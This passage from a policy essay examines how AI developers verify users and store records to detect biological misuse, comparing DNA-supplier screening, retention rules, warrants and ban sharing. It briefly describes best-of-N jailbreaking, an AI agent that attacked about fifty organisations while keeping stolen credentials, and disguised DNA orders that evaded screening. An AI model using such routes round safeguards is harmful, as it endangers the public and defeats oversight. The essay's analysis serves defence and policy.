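Suppose ten of the 100 dangerous users in the example are verified insiders. If the developer ignores dual-use flags from verified users, it misses all ten. If it counts those flags as before, only about one in 4,900 verified users with three flags is dangerous. The developer needs other evidence, such as a request for help hiding a DNA order, work unrelated to the approved project, or a warning from a colleague. Colleagues may notice things that never appear in a chat, which is a good reason for OpenAI to require a way to report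 misconduct.

Impostors are a separate problem. One researcher in Anthropic's biological cases used an automatically generated account to reach Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Checking photo ID and business registration would make this harder, but a determined state could supply real documents for a front company.

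An attacker could also take over the account of someone who has already passed verification, which is worth more to them than an ordinary account. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December 2026 even Defense users will need a form that resists phishing.

### How DNA suppliers check an order

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Careful suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, gives its members a common protocol for these checks.

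Suppose the virologist orders part of a viral gene. The supplier's software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks the virologist's identity, institution and address, and screens the virologist against sanctions lists. If the sequence matches, a specialist decides whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. If the match matters, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and may ask for evidence of biosafety approval. It fills the order only if the answers are satisfactory. American government guidance advises suppliers to contact the FBI about orders that remain worrying.

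AI developers could learn from how DNA suppliers screen orders. A supplier asks for an explanation before it refuses an order, and a flag on one order needn't make the next one more suspicious. By contrast, OpenAI's additional checks can slow down a virologist's whole account without anyone asking about the research.

DNA suppliers have an easier job screening customers than chatbot providers do. They have far fewer customers than ChatGPT, know exactly what each one wants, and have a delivery address. They can also wait a day for a screening result, a delay that chatbot users would not tolerate for every question.

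### Weak rules and two embarrassing tests

Governments have mostly relied on guidance and funding conditions. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American safeguards.

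Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers didn't have to follow it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. A customer turned away by one supplier may therefore be able to find a less careful one, much as a banned AI user can switch to another model.

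Public tests of customer checks are rare, and the best-known results are poor. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist used an invented company name to order a modified piece of smallpox DNA, far too short to be dangerous, and the supplier delivered it to a home in London.

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at MIT, ran a larger test with the FBI's approval and reported it in 2024. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six suppliers shipped them. The disguises were meant to defeat the sequence check, so the test doesn't show how well the customer check works on its own. It does reveal a weakness in combining the two, because a supplier that questions customers only after the software flags a sequence won't question anyone who fools the software. Neither test measured how often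 suppliers turn away legitimate scientists.

AI developers have the same weakness if they ask about a user's purpose only after a flag. Trusted access avoids this for the most sensitive help, because everyone has to explain their purpose before they get that help.

### Who is shut out

Biologists without an organisation can't apply for either of OpenAI's biology programmes. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, members suggested the application form for Trusted Access, but that doesn't help these biologists.

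Students depend on their university or supervisor for access. OpenAI's approved uses include supervised education, but a student can't get access alone if their university hasn't applied. Small laboratories can apply but may struggle to meet the conditions. OpenAI's form mentions dividing sensitive duties among staff, which is hard in a company of three people.

Other applicants may fail for reasons that more paperwork can't fix. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These are reasonable concerns about a government, but a scientist can't change their country's laws.

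Exclusion does less harm if the developer treats it only as a lack of permission and not as a warning sign. If 80% of biologists are verified and no dangerous users are, being unverified has a likelihood ratio of only 5, and it would count against 20,000 harmless biologists.

### Sponsors, outside verifiers and anonymous credentials

The simplest remedy is to accept more kinds of evidence. Anthropic lets small security firms that lack an industry accreditation qualify for the Red Team tier with a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a redacted example of recent work. A biology programme could accept publications, a safety officer's approval or a reference from an established laboratory.

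Sponsorship would help people who have no institution. A university or community laboratory could vouch for a visiting researcher and agree to supervise the project. OpenAI already uses the word in a narrower sense, to mean paying for trusted developers of biodefence tools to use GPT-Rosalind. Taking responsibility for a stranger is risky, though, so well-connected scientists would find sponsors more easily.

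An outside body could check researchers once on behalf of many companies. SecureDNA, a non-profit that provides screening software, has developed certificates that let an authorised laboratory order particular restricted sequences without answering the same questions each time. For AI, a shared verifier would save a small laboratory from applying separately to every developer. Anyone it refused would need to be able to appeal to a different body, as with a Cifas fraud marker.

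Such a body wouldn't have to tell the developer who the scientist is. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing their identity. A credential for biologists could work like this:

1. A university or professional society checks the virologist's identity, training and project.
2. It issues a digitally signed credential stating that the holder may use a particular level of biology help until a certain date.
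3. The virologist's device uses cryptography to prove to the AI developer that it holds a valid credential, without disclosing the name on it.
4. The developer receives a code that stays the same whenever the virologist uses its service but differs from the code any other developer sees.

The fixed code would let the developer recognise a banned user who opens a new account with the same credential. The different codes would stop developers from combining their records of one person. The issuer could cancel the credential if the virologist left the project.

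An anonymous credential doesn't stop its owner from lending or selling it, and it can't reveal a change of intent. It also hides some of the information that makes trusted access useful. A developer that doesn't know where the virologist works can't compare their questions with their employer's work, unless the credential includes a general description of the project. The developer would need the issuer's help to identify someone in an emergency, so both would have to agree in advance on what evidence justifies that. Developers will probably insist on knowing a user's name before allowing access to the most dangerous capabilities, but proof of eligibility should usually be enough for ordinary dual-use questions. Accepting that proof would let independent biologists qualify for access, which they can't do now.

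## What a risk score must store, and who can obtain it

To score an account's risk, a developer has to keep some record of earlier conversations to compare with later ones, whereas a filter that judges one message at a time can discard each message immediately. What the developer keeps affects how well it can detect misuse spread over a long period and whether a wrongly flagged user can show that the developer made a mistake. The police can also ask for those records.

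### Four things a developer could keep

Suppose a virologist's account receives 14 biology flags in May and the developer restricts the account in August. The table shows what each kind of record would allow.

| What the developer keeps | Detection | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | Can connect messages that looked harmless separately | Reviewers can see the whole project, and everything else the user wrote | Both sides can refer to the text |
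| Flagged excerpts | Misses links to unflagged messages | Reviewers see the worst passages without much context | The user can explain the passages but has to supply the context |
| Dates and number of flags | Finds only repetition | Reviewers have nothing to read | The user can only deny that the flags were right |
| A risk tier that expires | Remembers only that the account recently seemed risky | Reviewers have nothing to read | The user can wait |

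Storing less data protects privacy, but the virologist can contest almost nothing if the only record is the number 14. If they had the text of the questions, they could point out that 12 of them came from a vaccine project.

A count of flags also preserves the mistakes of an old classifier. After an improvement like Anthropic's August update to Fable 5, a developer that still had the conversations could run the new classifier over them and drop many of the old flags, but one that had kept only the count couldn't tell which flags to drop.

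An expiring tier is good enough for a temporary slowdown, because waiting a week may be easier than appealing, but it's a poor basis for a ban.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, Anthropic didn't store some business customers' prompts or Claude's answers, except where it needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still kept the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, so a flag could remain after the message that caused it was gone.

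On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company will keep prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses with zero-retention agreements could stay on older models under their existing terms, or turn on retention for the part of the organisation that wanted the new ones.

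Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping one version gets through. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September report. An AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, passing tasks to other agents and keeping stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next.

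By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. Each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If a virologist's work often triggers flags, Anthropic could keep much of their data for longer.

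A 30-day retention period seems better suited to hacking than to biology, where a dangerous project may take months. Someone who asks one important question every two weeks would have at most three on record at any time. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer, but only if a classifier recognises them individually. Messages that look harmless on their own, which were the reason for storing everything, would still be deleted after 30 days.

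Many customers objected anyway, especially in regulated industries. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they would have had to notify their own clients and update contracts. Some also work under rules that would bar an Anthropic reviewer from seeing privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

On 1 September, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a replacement and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the replacement was ready. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this temporary exception applies only to customers' own internal business applications, and real-time classifiers still check every request. For some customers, then, Anthropic gave up the stored data that it had said effective detection required. The exception is easier to defend for a bank's internal software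 than for a public chatbot, because the bank knows its employees. But it also shows that large customers could negotiate over monitoring, which an individual subscriber can't do.

### Letting the customer hold the records

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta in November. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and automated systems look for patterns across them. When the systems find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can then look up the conversations and investigate. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations.

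OpenAI previewed a similar system two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls it Private Safety Processing. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who can then choose to share the conversations in an appeal.

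By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of business use of its models for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. The table compares the main alternatives with Anthropic's rules.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Can the developer's staff read them? |
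|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | No |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | No, unless the customer shares them |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
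| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Yes |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify the customer in writing first. This notice is fair to a law firm with confidential files, but it would also alert a front company, which could then switch to another provider.

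Encryption doesn't remove the need for trust in any of these systems. The monitor has to read conversations to find patterns in them, so some software must be able to decrypt them. The customer relies on the developer or cloud provider to ensure that only that software can.

Still, these designs make appeals easier. A drug company's safety officer may recognise an approved vaccine project at once, whereas an outside reviewer might need days to check it. The company also has the full conversation, which it can use to challenge a decision.

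The designs work badly when the customer itself is dangerous. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case, which resold access in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, would have received the warnings about its own users. OpenAI would at least know that such a customer had set off a severe biology alert, but its staff couldn't read the messages to check whether the alert was right. OpenAI would have to ban the customer based on the alert alone, ask the customer for evidence, or do nothing.

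### When the score outlives the conversation

Individual subscribers can't keep their records in a private cloud account. If they delete a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. But if Anthropic's automated systems have flagged the conversation as a violation, the company may keep it for up to two years and the classification score for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

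Anthropic could therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation behind it. Suppose a classifier flags a student's question about toxins in December 2026. Anthropic may delete the question by 2029 but keep the score until 2033. If the score contributed to a ban in 2030, neither the student nor a reviewer could check whether the flag was right.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses old scores in this way. It might keep them to recognise repeat offenders or to measure how its classifiers have changed. For recognising repeat offenders, a reviewer's short written finding would be more useful than a score alone. Measuring classifiers doesn't require keeping the student's name with the score. Unless a person has confirmed the violation, Anthropic should delete the score along with the conversation, or at least stop counting it against the account.

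When a user deletes a flagged conversation, it disappears from their history immediately, but Anthropic may still have a copy. A developer that relies on such a copy to ban someone should show it to them during an appeal. It could leave out any answer that was itself dangerous, but it has no such reason to leave out the questions, which the user wrote.

### What a hashed identifier hides

Business customers can reduce what a developer learns about their users by sending a hashed email address or user number instead of a name, as with the safety identifiers described earlier. OpenAI overstates the protection when it describes this as a way to avoid passing on any personal information.

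A hash function always turns the same input into the same string of characters. Nobody can easily reverse it, but someone with a list of a billion email addresses could hash each one and look for a match. At 10 million guesses a second, that would take 100 seconds. Internal user numbers may be even easier to guess if they are assigned in order.

The business can prevent this by adding a secret key before it hashes the address, because outsiders can't test their guesses without the key. But the business can still work out whose code it is, so the police could ask it for the name. Hashing the address also leaves the messages unchanged, so if the virologist pastes in a grant application with their name at the top, anyone who reads the messages can identify them.

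The score works only if each person's code stays the same. A constant code lets OpenAI link everything that person asks through that business, so it is a pseudonym and doesn't make the person truly anonymous.

### Warrants, subpoenas and emergencies

OpenAI (2025) requires American authorities to get a warrant or equivalent before it hands over content, meaning the text and files that users send and receive. A subpoena or court order is enough for other data, such as a name, email address or payment history. Irish law generally governs European users' data, and Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge.

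A risk score is not clearly content or non-content data. OpenAI's developer documentation describes classifier results as metadata derived from content. If a court treated a score as non-content data, the police could learn that someone had a high score for biological misuse without the warrant they would need to read the messages. A score can be more damaging than the messages because it can cast suspicion on someone without the context that might clear them. Developers should commit to demanding a warrant before disclosing either scores or messages.

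OpenAI requires authorities to unambiguously identify the accounts they want, which is a useful safeguard against mass requests. A demand for every account flagged for biology, for example, shouldn't meet its rules.

The number of requests is small but growing. The table combines half-yearly figures from OpenAI for late 2025 and early 2026, and from Anthropic for late 2025. The numbers in brackets are requests that led to disclosure, where the companies have published them.

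| Company and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI rose about two and a half times, from 309 to 794. The table leaves out US national security requests, which companies can report only in ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of these for the second half of 2025, so the true number could be zero or close to the total for all other requests.

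OpenAI disclosed content from only 84 accounts in that half-year, out of hundreds of millions. But a single warrant can expose a great deal about one person, as it did for the father in San Francisco whom Google reported.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement on its own initiative, compared with the 146 requests for content it had received in the previous six months. Users have weaker protection when the company volunteers information. A warrant normally requires a judge's approval, and OpenAI promises to notify the user before it complies, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances. OpenAI can report someone without a judge's approval, and the person may never find out.

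Deletion limits what anyone can obtain, but the police can delay it. OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days if the police ask it to while they seek a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again. A conversation due for deletion after 30 days could be kept for about seven months. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts.

People involved in lawsuits can also request user data through civil subpoenas. OpenAI reviews these subpoenas, hands over only what the law permits, and notifies users where legally possible and appropriate (OpenAI, 2026). The virologist's former employer might subpoena the virologist's data in a dispute over who owns a discovery, even though the developer stored it to look for signs of weapons development.

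The main privacy argument against long retention is that a developer can't guarantee that nobody will ever use the conversations for something else, even if it collects them for a good reason and guards them carefully. Michael Geist's comparison of chatbots with search engines and email also applies, because people may stop asking about an illness or a legal problem if they expect a record of it to last for years. The developers' best reply is that context can protect innocent users as well as expose attackers. OpenAI argues that seeing related interactions together helps distinguish legitimate work from misuse. That is true if reviewers look for innocent explanations and the developer deletes the context after the review.

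A business that stores its own conversations may also receive the police request for them. Anthropic already encourages agencies to approach its business customers directly where possible. The virologist's employer would then decide whether to challenge a warrant, and it might care less about an employee's privacy than about staying on good terms with the authorities.

### Sharing bans between companies

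AI developers publish little about what they tell each other. OpenAI says in its *EU privacy policy* that it receives information from "trusted security and safety partners" to prevent abuse. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists two industry groups that OpenAI works with, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition. Neither document shows that developers exchange lists of banned users.

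Developers sometimes warn each other, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case. They have a reason to share more, since a banned attacker can otherwise start again with another developer and a clean record.

Each mistake would do more harm, though. Suppose five developers each wrongly ban 100 different biologists, all of whom use all five services. If the developers keep their bans to themselves, 500 people each lose one account. If every developer copies the others' bans, those 500 people each lose all five.

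Copied bans can also look like new evidence. If company B bans the virologist only because company A did, a reviewer at company A may later see B's ban and take it as confirmation. A shared record should therefore state who made the original decision and whether anyone else has examined the evidence.

Developers can safely share a lot without naming anyone. A description of a new jailbreak, or of how a reseller disguises its traffic, helps other companies look for the same behaviour. As with Cifas fraud markers, developers should share a person's identity only on evidence strong enough for a police report, and they need a way to withdraw it from every company that received it. Hashing the names wouldn't remove the need for these safeguards, because every company could still recognise the same person.

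### Measuring the model instead of the user

A developer can learn a lot about misuse without scoring individual accounts. Software could summarise conversations, group similar summaries, and show analysts only a description of each group. Anthropic built such a tool, Clio, in 2024. If analysts could see only groups of at least 1,000 accounts (an illustrative threshold), they might discover that many users were asking how to get round DNA screening, but not who those users were. The threshold would protect the privacy of a lone virologist, but it would also keep analysts from noticing a lone attacker.

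Another approach is to judge the model's answers. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for psychological harm, looking for eight kinds of behaviour by the model, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human relationships. The team chose to examine answers partly because this limits the need to label sensitive things users have written, and partly because developers can change the model's behaviour most directly. The team, based at Microsoft, includes Isak and Dressman, who also proposed keeping a list of the harmful capabilities each user has obtained.

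A simple classifier first picks out answers that might contain one of the behaviours, and a large language model then checks those. On human-labelled answers, the system had an average precision of 86% and recall of 76%. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the first step cut the number of checks by the large model by 97.1%.

Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Akpinar and colleagues chose the labelled answers to include many positive cases. Only one person labelled them. But a false alarm does less harm here, because it makes the model's record look slightly worse rather than accusing a user. The researchers don't treat a single detection as evidence that someone has been harmed, since one affectionate reply may be innocuous.

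A developer could use the same method to count how often its model gives detailed help with growing dangerous pathogens. If the number rose after an update, the developer could retrain the model or strengthen its filters for everyone, without needing to know who had asked or why.

The totals would reveal almost nothing about the most dangerous users. In the opening example, 100 dangerous people with ten conversations each would produce 1,000 of the 10 billion conversations. Even if the model helped in every one, the overall rate would rise by only one in 10 million, too little for any analyst to notice. Retraining might still stop the model from giving one of those people the answer they wanted. But if that person then tried hundreds of other ways to get it, the developer would need a record linked to the account to see that the attempts were related.
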